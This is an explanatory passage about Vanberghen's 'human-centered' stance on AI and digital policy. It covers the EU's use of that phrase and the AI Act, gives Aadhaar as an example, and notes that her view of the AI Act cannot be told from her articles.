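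ISAIL calls Vanberghen "a leading advocate of a human-centered approach" to regulating cyberspace and AI. The phrase is standard in EU documents, where it generally means that technology should serve people, respect their rights and stay under their control. The European Commission says its work with India promotes a "human-centric approach" to digital change, and one stated purpose of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI.

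Vanberghen mostly emphasises the first of these. In the article on India she writes that digital connectivity is "above all about people and their empowerment", and that it gives people in towns and villages more choices. She used her tweets in a similar way, to show citizens what a policy does for their daily lives. She says much less about protecting people from the technology itself. With Aadhaar, for example, a villager can open a bank account with a fingerprint. That is a real benefit, and it makes the system centred on people in her sense. Someone concerned mainly with rights would also ask what happens when the scanner fails to read the finger, and who else can see the record.

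That leaves her view of the AI Act unclear. She does not mention it in her articles on India and rare earths, and ISAIL's description of her as an advocate does not mention any particular rule. A supporter of human-centred AI could think the Act's risk-based duties too weak, about right or too heavy for European companies. Both articles give her Commission title, but that does not show her opinion of the Act.
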